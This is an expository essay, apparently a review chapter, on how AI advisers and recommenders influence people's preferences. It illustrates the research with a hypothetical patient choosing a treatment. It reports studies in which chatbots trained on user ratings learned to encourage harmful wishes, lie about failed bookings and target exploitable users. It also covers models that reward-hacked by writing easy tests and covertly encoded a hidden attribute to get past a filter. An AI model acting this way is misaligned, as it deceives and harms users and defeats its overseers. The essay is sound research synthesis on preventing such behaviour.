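| Every state she could reach, each with a veto | Doing nothing may be the only option |

Two of these correspond to baselines for a path-specific objective. Freezing Mara's starting state means scoring by who she was then, while using a drift rule or a silent default policy means scoring by who she would have become.

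In the first row, Bob doesn't want a recommender to show him conspiracy theories, and would give the first one a score of −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores the next one at 100. If the system looks three steps ahead, converting him brings −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so it converts him. A system that looks only one step ahead doesn't. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases like this, a system that looks far enough ahead will always convert the person if his converted self can give a higher average score than his original self ever would.

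Making a system look less far ahead doesn't always solve the problem. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a short-sighted recommender chooses it.

Scoring by the person's final state is even more permissive, since converting Bob raises the score immediately. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles this kind of scoring, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. That could help explain why chatbots flatter.

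Scoring outcomes by what the original person wants can still give an AI system a reason to change him. Their example is Derek, whose great ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. He hasn't pursued it, but an AI system could motivate him to. If the system scores outcomes by Derek's present ambition, it turns him into a poet and goes on encouraging him even though he then hates it. Scoring by what he would have wanted without the system gives the same result, because he would have kept the ambition. The system changes what Derek wants in the course of making him a poet, though that change isn't its aim.

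The last row is their own proposal. A policy π passes if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every state θ that the person could reach

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as scored in state θ. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for some states without making it worse for others. This allows influence that every version of the person would welcome. It also gives a veto to versions that only manipulation could produce. A Mara who had heard the frightening story might think it reckless to explain the trial, since the explanation could lead her to choose B. Her veto would block the explanation even if nobody ever frightened her. Averaging over possible selves would outvote her, but it could also outvote a version of Mara who was right.

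Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk bad influence or are too cautious to be much use. They also show why better mathematics may not solve the problem. We can keep the numbers in Bob's case but make him a man who hates exercise and would come to love it if someone got him started. Many people would now want the system to influence him, although the model is the same.

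In this model Bob can score what happens to him but can't directly score how his judgement changes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a reward might capture autonomy better if it also depended on the change from one cognitive state to the next. Bob could then object to becoming a conspiracy theorist and still welcome a push to take up running.

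## Checking whether people are still influenced

An adviser who gains nothing by changing Mara's mind may still change it, and in the same direction every time. Suppose he can choose between two home nurses. The first raises recovery on B to 70 and keeps her opinions to herself. The second raises it to 71 but tells every patient alarming stories about B. With the path-specific objective, the adviser scores both as though Mara's chance of picking A will stay at 0.3, so the first nurse scores 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 70 = 73 and the second scores 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 71 = 73.7. He therefore sends the second nurse to Mara and every patient like her, and they all hear the stories even though he isn't trying to frighten anyone.

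### Stable and unstable states

Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate state stable if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. A path-specific objective removes the agent's reason to look for those spots, but this protects people only if their minds are stable in the same sense. Political beliefs might be stable, because most people already live among influences that pull in many directions. The beliefs of a patient who received her diagnosis last week seem less likely to be stable.

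Proving that a state is stable is much harder than proving that it is unstable, which takes only one example. If deliberate influence could harm a state, some sequence of actions would harm it, and an agent might take those actions for another reason. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat stability as an empirical question and a matter of degree. They imagine a user whose existing beliefs mean that the content he finds most interesting would also radicalise him. A recommender designed only to interest him would radicalise him about as reliably as one designed to radicalise him. They call effects like this incentivised side effects and leave them largely to future work.

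### When something else stands in for the protected variable

Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, showed that the problem can also arise within the calculation meant to prevent it. In their example, a mobile game chooses opponents for new players to sell weapons. A new player loses to a stronger opponent with an expensive weapon, attributes the loss to the weapon, and buys one.

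To remove the incentive, the designer has the system predict purchases as if the player still ranked the weapons as she did before the match. This works in simple cases. Suppose the game sells two equally good swords, one of which is flashier and costs more. Losing to either sword teaches the player that swords are useful, but only the flashy one distorts her ranking. When the system uses her original ranking, it predicts that she will buy the cheaper sword whichever one she sees, so it has no incentive to show her the flashy one.

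If an expensive mace that is just as good replaces the flashy sword, someone who watches the mace in action also starts to learn how to fight with one, so her knowledge and her ranking change together.

| | Her knowledge | Her ranking | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses to a sword | How to use a sword | Unchanged | The sword |
| Loses to a mace | How to use a mace | Mace on top | The mace |
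| What the system must score | How to use a mace | Unchanged | Nobody has seen this |

If the system has learned that rankings determine purchases, it will predict in the last case that she buys the sword, and the remedy works. If it has learned that knowledge determines purchases, it will predict the mace and go on matching people with mace-wielders. Both models fit everything the system has observed. More data might settle the matter, but the few players who see the mace and keep their original ranking may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how well the weapons perform and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then base its plans for everyone on the artist's behavior.

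A clinic could have this problem if it protected patients' wishes but gave an AI adviser credit for changing their beliefs. Patients who have heard the frightening story tend to dread B and remember a fact or two about it. A system that learned from their records might attribute their choices to the facts and give the story a high score, even though its designer had instructed it to ignore dread.

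The researchers who drew the original diagram agreed about side effects. They had already renamed their concept an "instrumental" control incentive to make clear that a variable without such an incentive can still change. Armstrong thought the problem was worse than a side effect, since the agent can learn to "behave as if it was specifically manipulating" the protected variable.

Another commenter gave an example of what the remedy does achieve. Suppose a site suggests five posts, one after another. Readers click on a cat post 50% of the time and a panda post 40% of the time, but anyone who has read one panda post clicks on every later one. Five panda posts would then bring 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts about 0.97. A system that ignores changes in taste predicts only about 0.66 clicks from the panda posts, so it suggests cat posts. But the commenter added that if every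 post on the site changed readers' opinions, no choice of posts would leave those opinions unchanged.

### Drift in a simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues' simulation comparing baselines was also an early test of stability. They trained a population of recommenders in 20 environments for 2,000 steps and repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. Each recommender learned to predict clicks. Every ten steps, copies of the best recommenders replaced the worst, which rewarded influence on users' tastes. In the path-specific versions, the researchers ranked recommenders by the clicks they would have earned if users' tastes had followed the baseline.

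This slowed the drift in users' tastes and added less than 15% to the training time. It didn't affect the growth in users' loyalty to the service, which the designers didn't mind the system increasing. But the drift didn't stop, and even random recommendations changed users somewhat. Accurate recommendations changed them faster, because an accurate system keeps showing people the same favourite topic, which narrows their tastes even when the system has no incentive to narrow them.

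Farquhar and colleagues could not say which version treated its users best, because they didn't know what ought to happen to people's preferences. They measured only how far tastes moved, which doesn't distinguish someone who discovers opera from someone whose tastes narrow.

### Charging for the change itself

An alternative is to estimate how much a system changes people and subtract that from its score. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed doing this before anyone deploys the system. They train a model on records of what past users saw and chose, use it to simulate how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender, and compare the result with changes they consider safe. The distance between the two is

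D = Σ_t E[*r*_t(*u*_t) − *r*_t(*u*_t^safe)]

where *r*_t(*u*) is the value of the item the user picks at step *t*, judged by preferences *u*. If a user now values an article at 8 but would have valued it at 2 had her preferences changed only in safe ways, that article adds 6 to the distance.

They used two reference points: the preferences that users started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The penalised recommenders maximised the sum of three scores, one from users as they had become and one from each reference point. These are the totals for simulated users, averaged over 1,000 runs:

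| Recommender | Users as they became | Users as they started | Users after random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Looks one step ahead, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Plans ahead, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The recommender that planned ahead without a penalty was the most engaging, but it had changed its users so that they enjoyed things their original selves would have found worthless. The penalty reduced its engagement by about 30%. The higher sum in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because maximising that sum was the recommender's objective.

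The method faces a harder test when nobody can observe users' preferences directly. A recommender trained entirely on the learned model of users still scored 15.52 when the researchers checked it against the true simulated users. However, the learned model overestimated the unpenalised planner's sum, putting it at 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. It still ranked the two planners correctly, but it underestimated the harm from the most manipulative system, which is the worst direction for an error. The researchers had also built the simulation so that users with certain preferences chose more predictably, which gave the planner something to gain by manipulating them. The gain from manipulating real users may be smaller or larger.

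Unlike a path-specific objective, the penalty would count against the second nurse, because it covers unintended changes. But it also gives the system an incentive to keep people's preferences close to the reference point. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that actively tries to keep preferences static. For example, an adviser trained with this penalty might have a reason to intercept the phone call from Mara's sister.

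### Training a chatbot to earn a thumbs-up

Unlike recommenders, which choose from existing content, a language model can write something new for each person. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effects of training such a model on its users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that behaved well in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

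| Conversation | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk about a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Support for the wish | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool has failed | Not hearing about the error | To say the booking had worked, or to discourage the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | A good experience soon after trying it | To leave out the risks |
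| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The conversations were only one or two exchanges long, so limiting how far ahead a model looks may not prevent this.

In a second experiment on the therapy conversations, most simulated users rewarded only good advice, but a minority would reward harmful encouragement. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from background details and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

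Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first was to mix ordinary safety training into each round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's results on standard safety tests. The second was to have another language model remove harmful-looking conversations before training. None of the four versions of this filter they tried was clearly best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model instead learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

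Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the difference from the original model vanished entirely. The researchers also had a model write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, which is uncomfortably close to Byrnes's prediction that a manipulative system would think of itself as giving helpful advice. (Written reasoning may not reflect how a model actually reaches its answer, so this is weak evidence about intent.)

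No real person took part, and the researchers chose what the simulated users would reward. They call the advice setting unrealistic. The results therefore show what this kind of training does with exploitable ratings, not how many people give them. There is at least one related case from a deployed product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened the influence of the main reward.

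### Manipulative methods and changed minds

Finding out how such systems affect people requires testing them on people. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro with 3,603 participants on public policy, 3,309 on finance and 3,189 on health. The finance group divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and the health group chose between two fictitious supplements. About a third of each group got the one-sided cards, a third talked with a model that had a covert goal but was instructed not to deceive, and a third talked with a version instructed to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear and guilt and false urgency.

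In the policy conversations, a second model searched the transcripts for eight such cues. It found at least one in 8.8% of replies from the model without manipulative instructions and 30.3% of replies from the model with them. The next table shows the share of participants who changed sides, calculated from the published counts. It includes only participants who began on the opposite side from the one the cards or the model promoted.

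| Subject | Cards | Covert goal only | Covert goal and manipulative instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, the manipulative instructions more than tripled the rate of manipulative cues but didn't significantly change how many people switched sides. The two versions of the model didn't differ significantly on finance either. On health, however, the manipulative instructions did increase the number who switched. The cards were unusually persuasive there, perhaps because they took the form of reviews from a focus group.

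People's behavior changed less than their beliefs. About 34% of those who read the policy cards agreed to sign a petition, compared with 39% and 40% of those who talked with the two versions of the model. Donations didn't differ significantly. In the finance task, 52% of card readers staked a bonus payment on their chosen investments, compared with 60% and 62% of those who talked with the model. In the health task, the model made no significant difference to whether people would pay for a supplement or ask to see an adviser. Participants in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures.

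Some cues were even associated with less influence. People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it blamed outsiders or questioned reliable sources. The model may appeal to fear when someone is already resisting, so the result doesn't prove that such appeals don't work.

Counting errors could also explain part of the gap between cues and results. The model that searched the transcripts was right about 95% of clear examples but only 57% of a set of difficult ones. Its agreement with experts was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lay people agreed with the experts even less.

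In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap by another method. They had 1,035 people in Britain and the United States ask GPT-4o for everyday advice on topics like loneliness, investing and privacy. Some versions of the model had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. Participants rated a relevant belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion on the transcripts. Nearly all the resulting scores were almost uncorrelated with how far people's beliefs had moved. The highest correlation, 0.14, came from a simple rating of how persuasive the conversation was overall. Language models asked to predict the change directly did better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46, but their predictions were still wrong by about 14 to 17 points on average.

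By contrast, *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reported a correlation of −0.89 between how manipulative a model was and how well its user resisted. The study tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, but GPT-4o played every user and a version of GPT-4o also judged the conversations. The correlation was also calculated from 65 averages, one for each model in each of five kinds of scenario, and averaging removes most of the variation between conversations. The correlation is probably better evidence of how GPT-4o plays a victim than of how people respond to manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues also found that the model they tested, when given manipulative instructions, used manipulative cues in 64.5% of its replies to simulated participants, about twice the rate with real ones.

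If a model's methods don't reliably predict the changes it produces in people, a developer can't measure one in place of the other. A model that rarely uses manipulative cues may still move a lot of people towards a goal they don't know about, and removing the cues would not protect them. A study that measured only beliefs would miss a failed guilt trip, though the attempt may still have wronged someone.

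The measure a developer trains against also matters. If she penalises manipulative cues, the model may learn to influence people in ways the detector misses, as it did in the booking task. If she penalises changes of mind, she discourages both the honest explanation and the frightening story.

### An order for the checks

Suppose Mara's clinic plans to introduce an AI adviser. The staff could start with checks that involve no patients and move on to slower, more expensive checks only if the system passes.

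They would start with the diagram. If any path runs from the system's advice through a patient's beliefs or wishes to whatever the training rewards, the system may gain by influencing her. Patients' ratings create such a path, even if the designers see them only as a measure of quality. This check can find a problem before anyone builds the system, but it misses the nurse with the alarming stories, variables that stand in for the protected ones, and any arrow the staff forgot to draw.

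The staff should then read transcripts, which show the methods the system uses. They should include conversations with the sorts of people whose feedback trained the system, particularly the most suggestible, because if it manipulates only 2% of patients, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of them. Even with every transcript, a reader may not notice that a true account is selective, or know what the system left out.

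The third check is to compare patients who use the system with a control group. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group was given one-sided cards. A clinic would do better to give its control group a balanced summary. It could also run a trial in which the system has a hidden preference for A with half the volunteers and for B with the other half. If both halves see the same evidence, but 70% of the first half choose A and only 45% of the second do, the system's preference accounts for the 25-point difference.

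Influence on individual patients may not show up in an average, though. If the system pushes some patients towards A and as many towards B, the overall share choosing A may not change. If it changes the choices of only 2% of patients, the share moves by at most two percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point change when about half of patients choose A, the clinic would need roughly 9,800 people in each group, almost as many as took part in all nine experiments by Akbulut and colleagues combined. The change may also fade. Shen and colleagues measured beliefs only straight after the conversation, so they couldn't tell whether the effects lasted.

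Finally, the staff can ask patients some time later whether they stand by their choices. This is better than asking at the end of the conversation, when people may be pleased with an adviser who has just misled them. In the policy study, participants rated the helpfulness of the model with manipulative instructions 4.24 out of 5 and that of the other version 4.25.

An experiment on shopping included a rough version of this later check. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 regular readers browsed a real catalogue of e-books and picked one to receive. When a chatbot actively promoted sponsored titles, 61.2% of people chose one, far more than when the titles were only placed prominently. Participants could also say whether they would rather keep the book or take a dollar. According to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), this comparison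 showed no significant drop in how they valued their books. The sponsored books may have been just as good, the dollar offer may be too crude a measure to detect a difference, or the people the chatbot persuaded may have stayed persuaded.

It may help to tell people how the adviser tried to influence them before asking whether they stand by the choice. In a study of 488 people, Smith and colleagues labelled a chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. People who saw the labels judged its advice to be more biased. But the chatbot had a harmful aim in every conversation, so we don't know whether similar labels would also make people distrust an honest adviser. Disclosure also doesn't help much if the influence has changed the standards a person uses to judge it, as the dean's psychologists changed Beth's.

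## Weighing respect for choice against helpfulness

Mara's adviser could pass all these checks by handing her a leaflet and leaving the room. He would hardly influence her, but she might misread the leaflet or give up before the page on side effects. Most patients with a hard decision want more help than that, and most ways of helping Mara also give him more influence over what she thinks.

Steven Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that one way to prevent manipulation would make an AI system less helpful. The system would give people information but have no preference about what they end up wanting. Byrnes thinks this matches ordinary ideas about manipulation well, but that the system would be bad at what he considers the most important use of advanced AI, which is to work out important things that people don't yet know and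 explain them. He doubts that it could explain a new and unintuitive idea without caring whether the listener understands it. A good explainer notices where the listener is confused and plans how to clear up the confusion. That plan aims to change the listener's beliefs and, since beliefs and desires are entangled, it also partly aims to change what the listener will want. Byrnes would like the system to resemble "a disagreeable nerd" who badly wants people to get things right.

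He makes this claim about systems that would resemble the human brain and offers no opinion on language models. A language model can often explain a familiar subject by imitating people who did care about their readers. Imitation seems less likely to work for a discovery nobody has explained before.

The path-specific objective had the same weakness until the designer credited the adviser for making Mara's beliefs more accurate, which gave the adviser a stake in what she believes. Several commenters on Byrnes's essay tried to say what kind of stake would be safe.

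### Caring about understanding but not about the conclusion

One commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that an AI system could aim for people to fully understand its evidence and arguments without aiming for a particular conclusion. If it found strong evidence of a danger, it would explain the evidence until people understood it. If they still dismissed the danger because of a prejudice, it would not look for a way around the prejudice.

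This seems to answer much of the objection. An adviser who wants Mara to understand the trial has good reason to find out what she has got wrong and try a better diagram, even if he doesn't want her to take A. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention, he would still explain the trial if her choice were already fixed.

Measuring understanding is harder. An adviser who is sure that the trial favours A may take Mara's preference for B as proof that she hasn't understood, and keep explaining until she gives in. To guard against this, he could check her understanding with questions whose answers don't depend on which treatment she prefers, such as how many patients in a hundred had nausea on B. Even then, he chooses which facts to explain first, and she will get tired before he has explained them all.

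Another commenter pointed out that a conspiracy theorist also wants his listeners to understand, and asked how anyone could tell from the inside whether he was one. That is a reason for the adviser to want Mara only to understand his evidence, not to agree with him. If he is mistaken, she remains free to find the evidence weak, whereas an adviser who wanted her agreement would keep pressing her.

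### Answering what she asked, and being open about the rest

A different commenter on the same essay would let an AI system influence beliefs only in certain ways, most of them short-sighted. Suppose a company asks the system to help write rules for future AI models. The system may explain the considerations the company asks about, but it shouldn't choose its words by predicting which rules will result. The commenter accepts that this restriction would sometimes make the system's help worse.

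In a clinic, answering only the questions people ask would fairly often make the help worse, because good advisers spend much of their time on questions that people didn't know to ask. Suppose Mara, a professional singer, is choosing between treatments A and B. She asks whether B causes nausea, and the adviser answers clearly and correctly. She doesn't ask whether A makes people hoarse, because the possibility hasn't occurred to her.

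The commenter would therefore also let the system speak up unasked, as long as it does so openly and gently. If it predicts that the obvious reading of a rule will turn out badly, it should leave a note explaining why rather than quietly framing the discussion to get a different rule. Mara's adviser could tell her that he thinks A would suit her better and give his reasons, instead of printing A's best results at the top of the page. She can then allow for his opinion when she listens to the rest of what he says.

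An AI system's openness is worth less if the user has to ask for it. In the same discussion, someone imagined an AI system that loves pink ponies and has instructions to disclose anything its user might find manipulative. It admits that it will keep describing possible futures in ways that make ponies look wonderful, and the user can accept this or forbid it. Someone else replied that a clever enough system could steer the user away from asking, arrange for another person to ask, or plan its behaviour in advance so that the honest answer sounded harmless.

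An adviser who took all of this advice would want Mara to understand, and would answer her questions, volunteer information that matters to her and admit his own opinion. Most people would describe a good doctor in roughly this way, so Byrnes's argument doesn't show that a respectful adviser has to be a poor one. This doesn't resolve his other worry, that a system with a strong goal of its own would gradually work around such limits. He also doubts that designers can simply leave strong goals out. When a commenter proposed building AI around virtues, Byrnes answered that people who get difficult things done mostly care directly about the result. He thinks the climate activists who achieve the most want climate change to stop, and don't just want to be good activists.

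### What short sight costs

In *MONA*, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues studied what an agent loses by ignoring later consequences. They compared their short-sighted agent, which relies on an overseer to judge long-term consequences, with one that received the same rewards but learned from everything that followed each step, as agents ordinarily do.

In one experiment, a language model earned reward for writing correct tests for a computer program and then for writing a program that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests and careless programs that passed. Its reward rose, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. The short-sighted version earned less reward but wrote better programs, so the extra reward from ordinary training didn't reflect better work.

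In another experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without nationality, while the short-sighted version came close to the best score possible without it. The short-sighted version did lose real accuracy this time, but the designers had chosen to accept that loss.

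Giving up a long route to an outcome is more regrettable when the route is a good one. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer scoring moves in advance would probably not have approved of it, so *MONA* concludes that a system trained this way would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

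Suppose patients who spend a morning on the ward before choosing a treatment are healthier a year later, for reasons nobody has worked out. An adviser trained on results could learn to send patients there, while one trained on a supervisor's approval would learn to do so only if the supervisor happened to like the idea. But the adviser trained on approval would also never learn to make some odd remark that leaves patients docile a year later. The supervisor couldn't have known in advance which practice would make patients healthier and which would make them docile.

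A supervisor who waits to see how things turn out before approving can end up rewarding the behavior that approval was meant to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues tested something similar with the loans, basing approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading the rewritten application. The model soon learned to covertly convey the nationality again. Similarly, a supervisor who approved of remarks based on whether patients later recovered would end up rewarding the frightening story.

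When an overseer approves actions without seeing their results, the agent's performance depends on the overseer's foresight. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested this in a small grid world where an agent should push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. With perfect approval, the short-sighted agent did the right thing 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour, the best agent never cheated but did the right thing only 11.9% of the time, mostly because it failed at the task. The comparison is uneven because Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, while the original researchers trained theirs for about a million. The result shows that an agent can be harmless because it fails at its task, but not how much a learned overseer would reduce performance after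 full training.

In January 2025, *MONA* advised against using the method on the systems of the time, which seemed too weak to justify the cost.

### A patient who is afraid of the pain

So far the adviser's usefulness has depended on helping Mara understand. Suppose instead that she understands perfectly and knows A would be better for her, but refuses it because the injections hurt.

Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, uses a similar case to criticise a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell wants AI systems to pursue people's preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are, so that they have a reason to ask before acting. Like economists, he treats a person's preferences as a ranking of complete future lives. Wright thinks there is no good way to describe the frightened patient on this account. If she ranks the life with the treatment higher and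 still refuses, the economist has to say that she has made a mistake and would change her mind with better information, even though she isn't short of information. A Kantian would say that she is acting irrationally, because she knows what she has reason to do and is giving in to fear.

A machine that satisfies preferences could conclude that the patient "really" wants the treatment, and then force or manipulate her into having it. If she also has a strong preference against manipulation, the machine will refrain, but Wright thinks it will still treat her like a child who won't take her medicine. A Kantian machine would assume that she wants to be happy and needs the treatment for that, but not that she has chosen it. It would first respect her decision, and then help her with her fear.

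A defender of Russell could say that the two machines will usually do the same thing. Both would ask her what she wants, and both might tell her about the anaesthetic. They differ if she keeps refusing. The preference-satisfying machine treats her refusal as evidence of what she wants, which enough contrary evidence can outweigh, while the Kantian machine treats it as binding even though she will be worse off. Giving her refusals more weight makes the first machine behave more like the second, but the first machine still treats them only as evidence.

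Some refusals seem to deserve less authority than others. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant Claude, argues that when someone is in an acute crisis, immediate safety should come before empowerment. A person who can't sleep, eat or think clearly may already lack control of her choices. But an adviser who wants to overrule someone has an incentive to find that she is in a crisis.

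In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that AI systems should protect people's long-term control over their lives as a goal in its own right, even if this sometimes makes the systems less useful. They argue that a system built to do what people intend will tend to change their intentions, because changing intentions is often the easiest way to satisfy them. In their simulations, AI systems that recommended actions could drastically change people's values even when the systems' influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences.

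A goal like this can also be paternalistic. Mitelut and colleagues think AI systems will increasingly have to judge what preserves people's agency, because people won't be able to predict the effects themselves. An adviser with that job might refuse to choose for Mara when she begs him to, because he thinks deciding is good for her.

### What people will pay to decide

If respect for choice is one value to weigh against others, it would help to know how much people care about deciding for themselves. Two experiments from 2014 measured this in money.

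In *The Control Premium*, David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler let participants bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's, and asked them how likely each answer was to be right. Given those beliefs, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the decisions if they cared only about money, but they did so in 64.9%. On average, they gave up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings to keep control.

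In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz had participants either make a decision themselves or delegate it to someone else. Participants also stated the least effort the other person would have to make for them to delegate. Their answers gave the researchers pairs of gambles, one for deciding and one for delegating, that each participant had treated as equally good. When the researchers later offered the same gambles as plain lotteries, with nothing to decide, participants valued the delegated gamble about 17% more on average. The difference reflects the value they had placed on the right to decide.

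We can apply the first of these figures to Mara. If the adviser put her on A, her expected recovery would be 80. If he explains the trial and lets her choose, it is 74, which is 7.5% lower. If she chooses without an explanation, it is 66, or 17.5% lower. Someone willing to give up between 8% and 15% of her expected recovery to stay in control would choose for herself if he explained the trial, but would otherwise let him decide.

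This is only an illustration, because recovery isn't money and other patients may care much more or less about control than the average participant. The experiments also measured only how much people value deciding for themselves. Mara still decides for herself when the adviser tells the frightening story, so a control premium doesn't measure how much people want to avoid manipulation. To measure that, an experimenter would have to find out what people will pay to avoid an adviser who says whatever will sway them.

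The right weight must also depend on what people are giving up. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, point out that people often give up control of a small task to gain control of a larger one. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided may not mind if she gets more done with help. Buijsman and colleagues worry much more about people losing control over their own decisions and values. Mara could reasonably let the adviser calculate her odds while deciding for herself how much nausea she is willing to bear.

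This division is hard to maintain if people lose the skill to check what they are told. Buijsman and colleagues describe students who gave better feedback on each other's work with an AI tool. When the researchers took the tool away, the students wrote shorter and vaguer comments. The study was too short to show whether their own ability had declined.

### When users like having decisions made for them

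Participants in the two experiments paid to keep decisions, but many users of AI systems give them away without being paid to. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really theirs, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. In typical examples, the assistant confirmed a user's belief that they were being persecuted, declared a user's partner toxic, or wrote romantic messages for a user to send word for word.

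Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The table compares those ratings with the average and shows how often the main sample contained clear signs that the harm had occurred.

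| What the conversation could distort | Clear signs of harm | Ratings where the risk was moderate or severe | Ratings where there were clear signs of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.048% | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | None found | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 0.018% | Above average | Below average |

People who had sent a message Claude wrote sometimes came back to say it "wasn't me", which helps explain the low ratings in the last row. People who had adopted a false belief mostly kept believing it, so they saw nothing to complain about. A company that used ratings to decide how much weight to give autonomy would therefore give it too little, especially for false beliefs.

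Users who gave high ratings may have been right to be pleased. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may have a robust wish to defer to others, and someone who asks what to do and gets a clear answer may have received the help she wanted. We also don't know how the same users would have rated a different answer. But the true rate of harm may be higher than the table suggests, because the researchers saw only single conversations and could count regrets only when people came back to express them.

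Their definition also depends more on where people end up than on how they got there. If the frightening story left Mara with true beliefs and a treatment that fitted her values, it might not count at all.

The study tested a preference model, the kind of program that companies use to score replies during training. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, picking the replies that this model scored highest did not much change how common such answers were. The program that judged the replies was unreliable. It sometimes gave different verdicts to two replies with identical advice because one of them added something like "but you know best", which Mara's adviser could also add to the frightening story.

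### Scoring assistants on six behaviours

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tried to measure directly how well AI assistants support people's agency. They used one language model to write 500 user messages for each of six behaviours and another to score 25 assistants' replies.

| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Helping someone act on an odd preference, such as a love of palindromes, without steering him back towards money | 42.1% |
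| Correct misinformation | Pointing out an error that the user didn't ask about | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Declining to settle something like whether to quit a job | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guiding a student who has asked not to hear the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Turning down the role of boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for missing information instead of guessing | 24.2% |

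These behaviours can conflict with one another as well as with helpfulness. Anthropic's models scored highest of any company's at deferring important decisions, with 59.5%, and lowest at avoiding value manipulation, with 25.1%. The models from xAI scored lowest at deferring, with 17.8%, but 52.0% at avoiding value manipulation. An assistant that readily pushes back will stop some people from handing over their lives to it, and will also argue with harmless eccentrics. (That can't be the whole explanation, since xAI's models were also the best at correcting errors.)

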